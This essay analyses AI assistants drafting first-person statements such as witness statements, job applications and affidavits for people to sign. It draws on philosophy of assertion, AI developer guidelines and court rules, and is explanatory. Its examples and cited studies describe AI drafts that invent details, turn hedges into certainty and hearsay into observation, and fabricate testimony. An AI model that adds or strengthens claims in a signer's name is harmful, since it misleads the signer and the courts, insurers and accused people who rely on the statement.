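# Whose knowledge is asserted when an AI writes first-person statements for someone else

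## How an AI draft can say more than its signer knows

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write emails, job applications, clinical notes, police reports and witness statements that they then sign or send under their own names. Readers take first-person claims in these texts, such as "I saw", "I managed" or "I believe", as reports from the person named. But the assistant did not see the events or do the job. It has only what the person typed or dictated, sometimes a few documents or pictures, and the patterns it learned in training. If the finished text contains more than the person told the assistant, that person may end up vouching for things they never experienced and do not know to be true.

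Suppose Maria, who was near a road accident, asks an assistant to write her statement. She tells it, "I was at the bus stop on my phone. I heard brakes and a bang and looked up. A cyclist was on the ground and a white van had stopped. My neighbour Tom said the van jumped the light. It was about half five." The assistant writes, "At 5:30 pm I saw a white van run a red light and strike a cyclist. The driver appeared distracted."

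Maria is the signer, the person in whose name the text is written and who signs, sends or submits it. The assistant is the drafter, meaning whoever composes the wording, human or AI. Maria's account is what she told the drafter, in her own words, before any draft existed. If she reads the draft and signs it, she adopts it, which makes the drafter's sentences hers. A claim in the draft is supported when her account contains it with the same source and the same degree of certainty. By that measure, very little in Maria's draft is supported beyond the presence of a white van and a cyclist.

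### Four faults and a loss

The most obvious fault is invention, a claim with no basis in the account. "The driver appeared distracted" is an example. Maria did not mention the driver, and the only distracted person in her account is Maria herself, who was on her phone. The word "appeared" makes the fault worse because it suggests that she watched the driver's face and drew a cautious conclusion.

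Maria said "about half five", which the draft changes to "At 5:30 pm". This is strengthening, which means making a claim more certain, exact or forceful than the signer made it. A ten-minute difference may not matter to anyone, but if a camera at the junction recorded a white van at 5:41, it would seem that either this was a different van or Maria was mistaken, even though she never gave an exact time.

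A source change keeps the event but alters how the signer knows of it. Maria heard brakes and a bang, then looked up and saw a cyclist on the ground and a stationary van. She could only infer that the van had hit the cyclist, but in the draft she "saw" the van "strike a cyclist". The inference could be wrong, since another vehicle may have hit the cyclist and driven off while the van driver stopped to help. Someone who reads only the draft has no reason to consider that possibility, which Maria's own account leaves open.

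Speaker error attributes one person's words or beliefs to another. Tom said that the van jumped the light, and the account does not make clear whether he saw it or heard it from someone else at the scene. The draft presents the claim as Maria's. "I saw a white van run a red light" also contains a source change, because it turns something she was told into something she saw. The two faults can occur separately. "The van ran a red light", without "I saw", would still attribute Tom's claim to Maria.

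The draft also leaves out "about", "on my phone", "looked up" and "Tom said", which helped the reader judge how far to rely on Maria. Such omissions can mislead without making any sentence false. If the draft had read only "I was at the bus stop. A cyclist was on the ground and a white van had stopped", every word would have come from the account, but most readers would still have assumed that she had been watching the road. The draft also no longer mentions Tom, whom the police or an insurer might have wanted to question.

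A draft can have all of these faults even if everything in it is true. The van may well have run the light with a distracted driver at the wheel, but Maria's signature would still give the weight of eyewitness testimony to something she did not witness. If Tom also gave a statement, an investigator would count two witnesses to the red light when there was at most one. Conversely, if Maria is mistaken about the colour of the van, a draft that repeats "white" is false even though it matches her account.

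Some of these faults require the drafter to add something, but others require only a deletion, which English makes easy. Many languages have grammatical markers, called evidentials, for the kind of evidence behind a statement. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* surveys 418 languages and finds no such markers in 181, markers for indirect evidence only in 166, and markers for both direct and indirect evidence in 71. Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, has four evidential verb endings, and Maria's account would need all of them: one for what the speaker knows directly (the cyclist on the ground), one for what the speaker sensed other than by sight (the bang), one for what the speaker inferred (the collision), and one for hearsay (the red light). To turn Tom's claim into Maria's observation in that language, a drafter would have to choose the wrong ending, not just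 drop a phrase.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, points out that English marks the source of a claim with optional words, which are the first candidates for deletion when a program shortens text. The paper is about the notes that AI agents store for later use. In one test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to condense eight notes into 25 words. Where a note carried its doubt or its source in brackets, the model kept the claim with that qualification 21% of the time, stored it as bare fact 28% of the time, and otherwise lost the claim altogether. Witness statements are shortened much less than this, and nobody signs an agent's notes. The mechanism still applies, because people often ask an assistant to make a text shorter and crisper, and "my neighbour Tom said" reads like padding.

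### Why fluent text can outrun the account

A language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, writes by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next, given the request and the text so far, and choosing among them. It learned those likelihoods from a large body of writing and from later training on rated answers. Maria's account influences the choice, but so do the accident statements in the training text, and "I saw" is a likely opening for such a statement whether or not the signer saw anything.

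The pronoun "I" therefore doesn't show that anyone vouches for a sentence. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), researchers asked a model whether it was conscious, and it produced a denial 23 times in 25. When they asked the same model for a diary, it described a human being's day. The paper considers the simplest explanation, which is that the model learned from human diaries and wrote something that looked like one.

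The less an account contains, the more the drafter has to supply. Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, describes a case similar to Maria's. A US immigration agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence of description and several images and asked it to compile the narrative for a use-of-force report. Sara Ellis, a federal judge, saw this on body camera video. She had found discrepancies between the official narrative and the footage, and wrote that the practice "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports", a suspicion rather than a finding about any particular sentence. The criminologist Ian Adams told Lauer that the method suits such reports badly because whether force was justified depends largely on what that specific officer perceived and thought at the time. One sentence and some pictures can hardly contain that, so a full narrative has to get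 it from somewhere else.

Training can also push a model to fill a gap it could have left. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce plausible falsehoods because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting ignorance, much as exams do for students. Their argument concerns questions that have right answers. A statement about a collision isn't a reply to an exam question, but readers expect it to say what the driver was doing, and a model with a habit of answering will tend to supply that detail.

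A related cause may explain why AI drafts lose the signer's doubts. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and models trained on those ratings learn to sound confident. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested were more likely to raise a text's certainty than to lower it when rewriting. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of a chest image, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. The researchers also tested whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. Two other explanations remain open. Models may pick up genre conventions (science journalism, for instance, tends to strip out hedges), or the later training on rated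 answers may favour decisiveness. If the genre explanation is right, Maria has reason to worry, since formal witness statements conventionally give exact times and things seen.

### From a routine email to a sworn affidavit

Most first-person drafting is routine. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) lists writing communications, documentation or instructions among the top five uses of AI at work, at 32%. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts writing at about 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of writing tasks involve changing existing text. In those cases the conversation contains some account that the signer could check the draft against, though few people would bother for a routine email. If an assistant adds "I checked the figures this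 morning" to a note to a colleague, the usual result is some embarrassment and a correction.

The stakes are higher in job applications, because the reader is choosing between people based on what they claim to have done. Civil Service Careers' *A candidate’s guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* allows applicants to the UK Civil Service to use AI for structure, grammar and clarity, but not to "inflate or invent" skills and experiences. Applicants must confirm that what they submit is true and accurate, and inappropriate use of AI can lead to rejection. The stakes are higher still for would-be judges. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Using artificial intelligence (AI)* requires every example to come from the applicant's own experience. Applicants who use AI to embellish that experience risk disqualification from this and future competitions and referral to a professional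 regulator. Both bodies forbid invention and strengthening in nearly those terms, and both hold the applicant responsible regardless of who chose the words.

At the top are statements on oath, such as affidavits, and written declarations under penalty of perjury. Under the United States Code's *Perjury generally*, a person who willfully signs such a statement commits perjury if it contains any material matter "which he does not believe to be true", and faces a fine or up to five years in prison. The test is belief, which makes it an awkward fit for the faults in Maria's draft. Suppose she trusts Tom. Then she believes that the van ran the light, and on the wording of the section she could swear to that much without perjury, though she has no knowledge of it beyond what Tom said. "I saw a white van run a red light" is another matter, because it is a claim about Maria herself, and she knows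 that she was on her phone. Yet if she skims the draft and signs without noticing, she has hardly done so willfully. The false claim goes into the record and the threat of prison has done nothing to stop it. (Courts also have separate rules about what a witness may speak to.)

The harm can go beyond the penalties for signers. If Maria's draft reaches a court, the van driver has the most to lose. Documents can also spread beyond their original readers. An email that Maria sends to a friend that evening can turn up months later in an insurance dispute.

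### Wording, responsibility and knowledge

Arguments about AI drafting often confuse three questions: who wrote the words, who is responsible for them, and whose knowledge they report. The assistant wrote Maria's statement, and she becomes responsible for it when she signs. Of what it reports, she knew about the cyclist and the white van, Tom at best knew about the red light, and nobody knew that the driver was distracted.

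Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons used ChatGPT to help prepare a brief in a New Mexico murder appeal, and the program made up police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Aarons filed the brief, and the state's supreme court fined him and held him in contempt for failing to verify it. The ruling settled who was responsible for the filing, but no one had the knowledge attributed to the witnesses.

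A signer who gets help with the wording may still know everything the statement claims. A good secretary can turn a rambling account into clear prose in which every claim has support, and a signer working alone can exaggerate. So a rule about who may choose the words is an imprecise way to protect the knowledge behind them. The law firm CMS describes one such rule that has been considered by a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales. The rule would require a declaration that AI has not generated the content of a trial witness statement, where generating includes "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the evidence". The first four change what the witness claims, but rephrasing may change only the wording.

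There is a practical reason to include it anyway. In *Godwin v Godwin*, an English dispute between two brothers over their father's burial, one brother and his former wife said that they had written their statements themselves and then used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. If so, the knowledge was theirs throughout. But Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* recounts that the original drafts were missing and that the court drew attention to their absence. The court could not be satisfied that the statements were in the witnesses' own words and, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), gave them less weight. With the first drafts, the judge could have compared the two versions and seen what ChatGPT had changed.

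## Theories of who makes the assertion

A newsreader reads out sentences someone else wrote, often reporting a third person's opinions, so "the speaker" could mean any of the three. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *Footing* (1979) that the plain notions of speaker and hearer are too coarse to describe how people talk. Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, takes the core of the idea to be Goffman's division of the speaker into three roles. EMCA Wiki, a reference site on the study of conversation, defines the animator as the person speaking, the author as the person who selected the words, and the principal as the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the words express. One person usually fills all three roles.

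If Maria reads her statement aloud in court, she is its animator. The assistant authored most of it. For Goffman, an author selects both the sentiments and the wording. A secretary who tidies up Maria's account selects only the wording, whereas an assistant that adds "The driver appeared distracted" also selects what to claim.

The principal is harder to identify. If it is the person whose beliefs the words express, it changes between clauses, from Maria to Tom to nobody. But Goffman also described the principal as the person committed to what the words say, and once Maria has signed, that is Maria throughout. The two descriptions nearly always fit the same person in ordinary talk, but they can easily diverge in an AI draft, because signing takes a second and commits Maria to every sentence without giving her a memory of the driver's face.

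### Knowledge and commitment

Philosophers disagree about what matters most to assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson proposed that a single rule governs it: a person must assert only what they know. He compares this to the rules of a game. The rule defines the practice, but a person who breaks it still makes an assertion, although an improper one.

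Williamson's best-known evidence concerns lotteries. Suppose a large lottery has been drawn but the result hasn't been announced, and a friend who is going only by the odds tells a ticket holder flatly, "Your ticket did not win." The statement is almost certainly true, and the friend has excellent grounds for believing it, but the ticket holder could still complain on finding out what it was based on. Williamson's explanation is that the friend didn't know the ticket had lost. The rule also explains why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion.

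By this standard, Maria should not sign "The driver appeared distracted". She doesn't know it, and even if camera footage later showed the driver texting, she would not have known it when she signed. She should not sign "At 5:30 pm" either, let alone "I saw a white van run a red light".

But if the statement omits "I saw", Maria may be able to assert it without breaking Williamson's rule. Most philosophers accept that people can learn things from what others tell them, so if Tom is a reliable witness and watched the van go through the red light, Maria may well know that it did. Readers would still take "The van ran a red light" as her own observation. The knowledge norm therefore rules out inventions and strengthenings but can allow speaker errors, because it concerns whether the signer knows something, not how she knows it.

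Jennifer Lackey raised an objection in *Norms of Assertion* (2007). A creationist teacher tells her class that humans evolved from earlier species because she recognises that the evidence supports it, though she can't bring herself to believe it. She doesn't know it, since knowing requires believing, but she seems to have done nothing wrong. Lackey concludes that an assertion need only be reasonable to believe. That would help many people who deliver other people's words, such as a press officer who privately doubts a well-supported official position, but it helps Maria much less. The teacher can rely on the work of biologists, whereas Maria was looking at her phone and has no better authority than herself on what she saw.

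On the commitment account, a speaker asserts a claim by taking responsibility for it. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), holds that someone who asserts a claim must justify it if challenged, and that hearers may repeat it and refer any challenge back to the person who first made it. Bart Geurts, in *Communication as Commitment Sharing* (2019), holds that the speaker becomes committed to the hearer to act as though the claim is true. Neither version requires the speaker to believe the claim.

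When Maria signs, then, she asserts the whole draft, including the claim about the distracted driver. Suppose an insurer relies on the statement and the van driver's lawyer asks for the basis of that claim. The insurer refers the lawyer to Maria, who can't provide one. In Brandom's terms, she is committed to the claim but not entitled to it. The commitment account explains why she is still responsible for the claim even though she never believed it, and the knowledge norm explains why she should not have signed the statement.

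Both accounts are harder to defend if she didn't read the draft. People who sign a contract without reading it are generally bound by it, but it would be odd to say they had told anyone what clause 14 contains. A defender of the commitment account can reply that a signature binds by convention, whatever the signer had in mind. That seems right about responsibility, but on that view the signature is much weaker evidence that anything described in the text happened.

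### Speaking for someone else

Spokespersons offer a precedent for the drafter's side of the problem. Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), asks how one person's act can count as someone else's. When a spokesperson says certain words, the company makes an announcement. This works because the company has assigned the spokesperson that role and the audience recognises it, much as certain pieces of paper are money because people accept them as money.

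An assistant that drafts Maria's statement has no standing to speak for her. The insurer doesn't know it exists, and the words count as Maria's only because she adopts them afterwards. An assistant with access to her email account is closer to a spokesperson. If it replies to the insurer on its own under her name, she hasn't adopted the words, and they are hers only to the extent that she authorised the reply in advance. Permission to "deal with my emails" is weak support for a first-person claim about a collision, and the insurer has not agreed to treat a program's output as her word.

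Lackey argues in *Group Assertion* (2018) that a group can assert something that no individual asserts, because a spokesperson with the right authority speaks for the group as a whole. A press officer can therefore settle the company's position by answering an unexpected question. If Maria gave an assistant comparable authority, perhaps it could also settle what she asserts.

Authority to speak for someone could let a spokesperson establish that person's positions, but not what the person has said. Larry Speakes, President Reagan's chief spokesman, admitted in his memoir *Speaking Out* (1988) that he had given reporters made-up quotations from Reagan at the 1985 Geneva summit. Speakes had the authority to state the president's position, and Reagan might have endorsed every sentiment in the quotations. But by presenting them as quotations, Speakes also claimed that Reagan had said these things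 in Geneva, which was false.

Whether the assistant itself asserts anything is a further question. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for an entity to assert: it must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A language model that has had only its initial training on text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to the material supplied), may change that, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that such models still cannot be sanctioned.

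It is doubtful that a model is sanctioned in the relevant sense when users give its bad answers a thumbs-down and developers retrain it on the ratings. A person caught in a lie loses the trust of those who heard it and has reason to care about that. If Maria discovers the invented driver, she can complain or switch to another product, but the assistant, as ordinarily understood, has no standing with her to lose. This argument is strongest for a model that forgets each conversation and weaker for one that keeps a long record of its dealings with the same person.

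Butlin and Viebahn also discuss people using AI to generate proxy assertions on their behalf, as Maria does. If they are right about sanctions, only Maria could have asserted that the driver was distracted, and she had no idea whether he was.

### Three answers and the test of ghostwriting

The simplest answer is that the signer asserts everything in the text. This is more than a legal convenience, because readers need someone they can question, and a signature identifies that person. If signers could disown whichever sentences an assistant had contributed, they could benefit from an exaggeration until someone noticed and then blame the software. The lawyer whom New Mexico's supreme court fined over testimony made up by ChatGPT would have had a defence. The rule also gives people a reason to read what they sign, though judging how well reading works as a check requires evidence about memory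 and attention.

Human ghostwriting partly supports this answer. Suppose a speechwriter gives a mayor who has never thought about trams the line "I believe this city needs a tram." The mayor reads the argument, finds it convincing and delivers the speech. The line is true because the mayor now believes it. Now suppose the line is "I remember riding the old tram with my grandfather." The mayor's approval can't make that true if the ride never happened. A signer can adopt a drafter's opinion as their own, but adopting an invented memory only makes them answerable for it.

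The boundary isn't always obvious from the grammar. "I have always believed in public transport" looks like an opinion but also contains a claim about the mayor's past. A speechwriter may also have heard about the tram ride from the mayor's sister, and the line may revive the mayor's own forgotten memory of it. But an observer may be unable to tell a mayor who remembers the ride from one who has only come to picture it.

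A second answer is that the AI shares responsibility. Maria did not ask for a distracted driver, and the assistant could easily have left him out. It is harder for a signer to notice such an addition among mostly familiar sentences than for the assistant not to make it. Professional ghostwriters accept a version of this view. Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI Guidelines for Ghostwriting* (2026), drawn up by a working group of writers, editors and agency heads, makes writers and clients "jointly responsible for the quality and accuracy of what they write". Under the guidelines, writers should check quotations against the original audio or source and verify any fact they find with AI. Clients should tell the ghostwriter if they used AI to generate source material, since it may contain the same kinds of error, which the ghostwriter could then faithfully repeat.

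A ghostwriter who invents a childhood scene can lose the client, the fee and future work. If nobody can sanction an AI assistant in that way, its share of the responsibility has to fall on someone who can bear it, most plausibly the company that trained it or sells the drafting tool. That seems a better version of the answer. The company doesn't assert that the driver was distracted, any more than the manufacturer of a faulty speedometer asserts that a car was doing 30. But it can be at fault for a product that puts such claims into people's statements when it could have made one that didn't. The company's fault doesn't reduce Maria's, because she could have struck the sentence out.

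Neither of these answers explains what is wrong with an invention that happens to be true. A third answer does. The sentence about the driver isn't based on anyone's knowledge, so the text gives a false impression of its basis, even if Maria is willing to take full responsibility for it. Srivastava (2025) argues more broadly in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* that AI text can separate words from human thought and so weaken the accountability that readers associate with authorship.

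Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, argues that in high-stakes settings an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate of its entitlement to do so, which the public can inspect and contest. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". The proposal draws on the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only when someone has a construction that proves it. Jülich is writing about verdicts that AI systems give in their own right. If the proposal were applied to drafting, the assistant would leave a gap in the statement for the driver's attention, since it has no grounds for a claim either way, and would note that the detail about the red light comes from Tom. The statement would read less smoothly but be more useful to an investigator.

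This view fits ghostwriting best. It explains why nobody minds that a speechwriter thought of the argument for trams, since the audience wants to know where the mayor stands and they learn this accurately from the speech. It also explains why a ghostwriter preparing a memoir records hours of interviews. But it can't apply one standard to every text that contains the word "I". Hardly anyone reads "I am delighted to announce" as a report of an inner state that somebody checked, and a wedding toast may embellish a story without misleading the guests. How much an invention misleads depends on what readers of that kind of text take the signer to be vouching for. This view also leaves the question of blame to the other two answers, which is reasonable, because an invented statement that happens to be true may cause no damage that anyone has to compensate.

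### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of intended values, to help train its model Claude. The document's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's and excludes even white lies, but it applies only to sincere assertions, meaning genuine first-person claims that something is true. It doesn't cover performative assertions, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. Claude therefore isn't lying if a user requests a persuasive essay and the essay argues for something Claude doubts, and it isn't breaching its honesty norms if the user asks it to lie and it does. Anthropic treats whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else as a matter of harm avoidance and Claude's broader values.

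Claude can therefore do the ordinary work of a speechwriter, such as writing "I believe this city needs a tram" without having a view on trams. If Maria says, "Write that I saw it myself," the sentence would not be Claude's lie, so Claude should judge the request by whom it could hurt, starting with the van driver. Anthropic lists helping someone make defamatory claims about real people as an example of harmful assistance.

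The distinction works less well when nobody asked for the false claim. Maria knows that "I saw" is not Claude's own testimony, so within the draft the sentence is performative. But by handing her the draft, Claude itself implies that it is a write-up of her account, which is misleading if the draft contains an unmarked invention. Anthropic wants Claude never to try to create false impressions in a user's mind, whether by outright falsehood, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. This arguably forbids the unmarked invention, though one could reply that a model which fills a gap out of habit has made a mistake and isn't trying to create any impression. The police officer and the insurer are even less protected, because the rule against active deception covers those Claude is interacting with, and they are not part of the conversation.

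OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the spec's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, with faithfulness as the foundation.

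Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes one of the new examples, which involves ghostwriting. A user who mentioned a pregnancy in a different conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out, even though it is true and the user supplied it. The example shows that telling the assistant a fact is not enough to justify including it in a message the user will sign.

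What the assistant may add is less clear, because being faithful to a person's intent is different from being faithful to their account. Maria wants a statement that the police will take seriously, and "I saw a white van run a red light" would serve that aim better than "Tom said". She presumably also wants to tell the truth and stay out of trouble, so a model that correctly inferred her intentions would not write it. A job applicant's intentions are harder to read. Someone who "helped with" a budget and wants a letter that gets an interview may be quite happy with "managed".

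*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it wants GPT to help users reflect on a choice, such as whether to send an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". The same reasoning applies to memories, so a good guess about what someone at the bus stop would have seen is not something Maria has said. The value of honesty is of limited help because, in Newsroom America's summary, it means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, while the draft is about what Maria knows. The value of care is more relevant because it includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on, and anyone trained to take witness statements would leave out a driver the witness never mentioned.

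Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems open to that criticism, and the applicant's "helped with" would have been a more useful test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

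In doubtful cases the assistant could ask the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, called for clarifying questions "as appropriate", and according to Mowshowitz the new version also tells the model to seek clarification as needed. Anthropic considers it a fault when Claude asks more questions than necessary in simple tasks that it carries out for a user. This guidance is so general that a model has to work out for itself that it needs to ask "Did you see the light yourself?" for a witness statement but not "How delighted are you?" for a thank-you note.

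## What courts require of a witness's statement, and what happened when AI wrote it

In a US federal court, Maria could not testify that the van ran a red light. Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of a matter, meaning that she perceived it. Maria was looking at her phone and didn't see the light. She could testify about the brakes, the bang, the cyclist on the ground and the stationary van. She also has personal knowledge that Tom told her about the light, but the rule against hearsay would usually stop anyone from using his remark to prove that the light was red.

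But the threshold is low. The judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find that the witness perceived the event, and the witness's own word can be enough. So a draft that changes "Tom said" to "I saw" also creates the evidence of personal knowledge that gets the claim admitted. The error comes out only if someone asks Maria where she was looking, which often doesn't happen. Under federal law, a written declaration under penalty of perjury can replace a sworn affidavit, and judges decide many civil cases on such papers without a trial. The signer must still have personal knowledge, but the judge can assess it only from the written record.

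In English civil courts, Practice Direction 32 requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. The statement must also say which parts the witness knows personally and which are matters of information or belief, and give the source of the latter. Maria could mention the red light if she attributed it to Tom, because these courts admit hearsay and then decide how much weight to give it. The assistant cut "Tom said", the attribution the rules require. Maria signs a statement of truth at the end, confirming that she believes the facts stated and understands that making a false statement without an honest belief in its truth can lead to proceedings for contempt of court.

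*Practice Direction 57AC* is stricter. It covers trial witness statements signed since 6 April 2021 in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial, property and inheritance disputes. These statements may contain only facts within the witness's personal knowledge, and the witness must certify that the words are their own. On important points the witness must also state how well they remember and whether documents have refreshed their memory. Maria's accident would not come before these courts, but if it did, "about half five" would have to stay, and a careful interviewer would ask how she knew. (She was on her phone, so she may have seen the time.)

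### Why lawyers may still write the statement

A lawyer may draft a statement that is required to be in the witness's "own words". The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report published in February 2026, quotes paragraph 3.13 of the best-practice guidance attached to Practice Direction 57AC. That paragraph allows a lawyer to take "primary responsibility for drafting", provided that the content comes from the record or notes of what the witness said and does not go beyond them. Under the guidance, lawyers should also avoid leading questions where they can, so a solicitor should ask Maria "What did you see?" rather than "Did you see the van run the light?"

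Dolan and Hill (2026) point out in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that police officers, too, properly write statements from what witnesses tell them, sometimes over the phone, and read the result back before the witness adopts it. A lawyer who notices that a draft omits a relevant fact may also suggest that the witness cover it. So the lawyer may raise the driver's behaviour with Maria, but the answer has to come from her.

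Paragraph 3.13 comes close to requiring that every claim be supported in the sense used here, with the interview notes standing in for the signer's account. This check works only if the notes exist. The Civil Justice Council warned that statements prepared using AI could mislead unless lawyers have to keep records, notes or audio of the interview. It also doubted whether a lawyer could use AI even to improve the wording of what the witness had said, since this appeared to go beyond what the practice direction permits.

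### The reasoning on memory in Gestmin

*Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013) sets out much of the thinking behind these restrictions. Gestmin, an investment company, unsuccessfully sued the bank over losses on shares in an oil refiner. The judge, George Leggatt, had to decide what people had said years earlier, and began by explaining why he would rely little on their recollections.

Leggatt wrote that a memory's vividness and a witness's confidence are poorer guides to accuracy than people tend to think. Remembering an event partly rewrites the memory of it, and information from elsewhere can get in. Litigation distorts memory further. A lawyer who knows which facts will decide the case drafts the statement, often long after the events. The witness reads documents, including some they never saw at the time, and the statement may go through several versions. Months later, the witness rereads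 it before giving evidence. By then, Leggatt argued, the witness's memory rests increasingly on the statement and other written material, true or false, and less on the original experience. He concluded that in a commercial case a judge should rely little, if at all, on recollections of meetings and conversations, and should work mainly from documents and known or probable facts.

If he was right, a bad draft can alter the witness's memory as well as the document. Maria might sign a statement that says "The driver appeared distracted" without noticing that sentence, reread it before the trial and then sincerely describe the driver's face under cross-examination. The law firm Dechert notes that the practice direction aims to keep the preparation of a statement from changing what the witness remembers. The direction also calls for as few drafts as practicable. An AI assistant can produce another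 draft in seconds, without the solicitor's fees that would otherwise discourage it.

In *Gestmin*, Leggatt drew on psychological research in general terms, so the experiments need to be examined separately. In *Kogan v Martin* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that he had not set a general rule and that judges must still make findings on all the evidence, including what witnesses remember. His advice to prefer documents also helps little when there are hardly any. A bank keeps emails and minutes, but after a collision at a bus stop the court may have little besides Maria's memory.

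### Four sets of rules about AI

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has one of the strictest rules. Under its practice note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, an affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. The note counts rephrasing as generating, as did the Civil Justice Council's later interim proposal for England and Wales. In exceptional cases, a party can ask the court for permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit.

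Singapore's courts took nearly the opposite approach. Their guide for court users does not prohibit using AI to prepare court documents, and nobody has to declare its use unless the court asks. A person may have AI write the first draft of an affidavit, but may not use it to create, embellish, strengthen or dilute evidence. Maria could therefore let an assistant change her wording in Singapore, though not in Sydney, but she would be responsible for noticing that it had changed "heard" to "saw".

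The interim English proposal was closer to the Sydney rule, though its declaration applied only to trial statements prepared with lawyers. It exempted "administrative uses" such as transcription and corrections to spelling and grammar, but a grammar correction can change the evidence. Maria said that a white van "had stopped", meaning it was already stationary when she looked up. If a grammar tool changes this to "stopped", she appears to have watched it pull up.

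The final report, published on 29 October 2026, changed the test. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), a witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. The working group wanted witnesses to give evidence in their own words, and stressed that its concern was the result of using AI, whatever the tool. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, notes that the declaration would not bar any particular product. A lawyer who prepares and signs a statement as a legal representative would not have to make the declaration.

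Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports 15 recommendations. The working group rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in written arguments or to name the tools they had used, and left responsibility for those documents with the lawyers named on them. It is sensible to treat arguments differently from witness statements, because a lawyer can check an argument against the law reports, while only Maria can check a claim about what she saw. The recommendations do not bind anyone until the committee that writes the civil procedure rules adopts them.

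### What counts as influence

The word "influenced" closes a gap in the interim proposal. Suppose Maria asks ChatGPT for a draft, reads it, and then types a statement herself, which now mentions a distracted driver. She could plausibly say that AI had not generated the statement, but hardly that AI had not influenced it.

But the word may also cover much that nobody objects to. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* say that even routine preparation and research could fall within it. For instance, a law firm's AI search tool might choose which old emails a witness sees before the interview, or an AI-generated chronology might remind the witness that a meeting came before a phone call. On a broad reading, AI has influenced the statement in both cases. A narrower reading would cover only AI that proposes wording or facts to the witness. That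 would be easier to apply, but it would exclude a chronology that got the order wrong and led the witness to misremember it.

The focus on results doesn't resolve this. Maria can't compare her statement with the one she would have written without AI, so she can't know whether AI influenced it. If Leggatt was right about memory, she may not notice that anything has changed, and could honestly sign a false declaration.

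It is also unclear whether the new wording allows AI to rephrase a statement. "Substantive content" suggests that rephrasing alone is acceptable, but the stated purpose is to keep evidence in the witness's own words. If ChatGPT reworded every sentence of a statement without changing any facts, the statement would seem to satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. The rule committee could settle this by giving examples.

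### R v Gibson and the Arizona video

Jerome Gibson pleaded guilty to offences that included grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and received 44 months in prison. At his sentencing, the prosecution relied on a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected the victim. According to Dolan and Hill, a police officer had produced it by uploading the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asking for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer wanted it to meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline, achieve the highest sentence and "make a judge or reader weep".

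The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and said that the police must never produce witness statements "in this way". Gibson's sentence still stood. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied on only a few facts from it, including that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had said both in her interview. The officer has since been removed from frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases.

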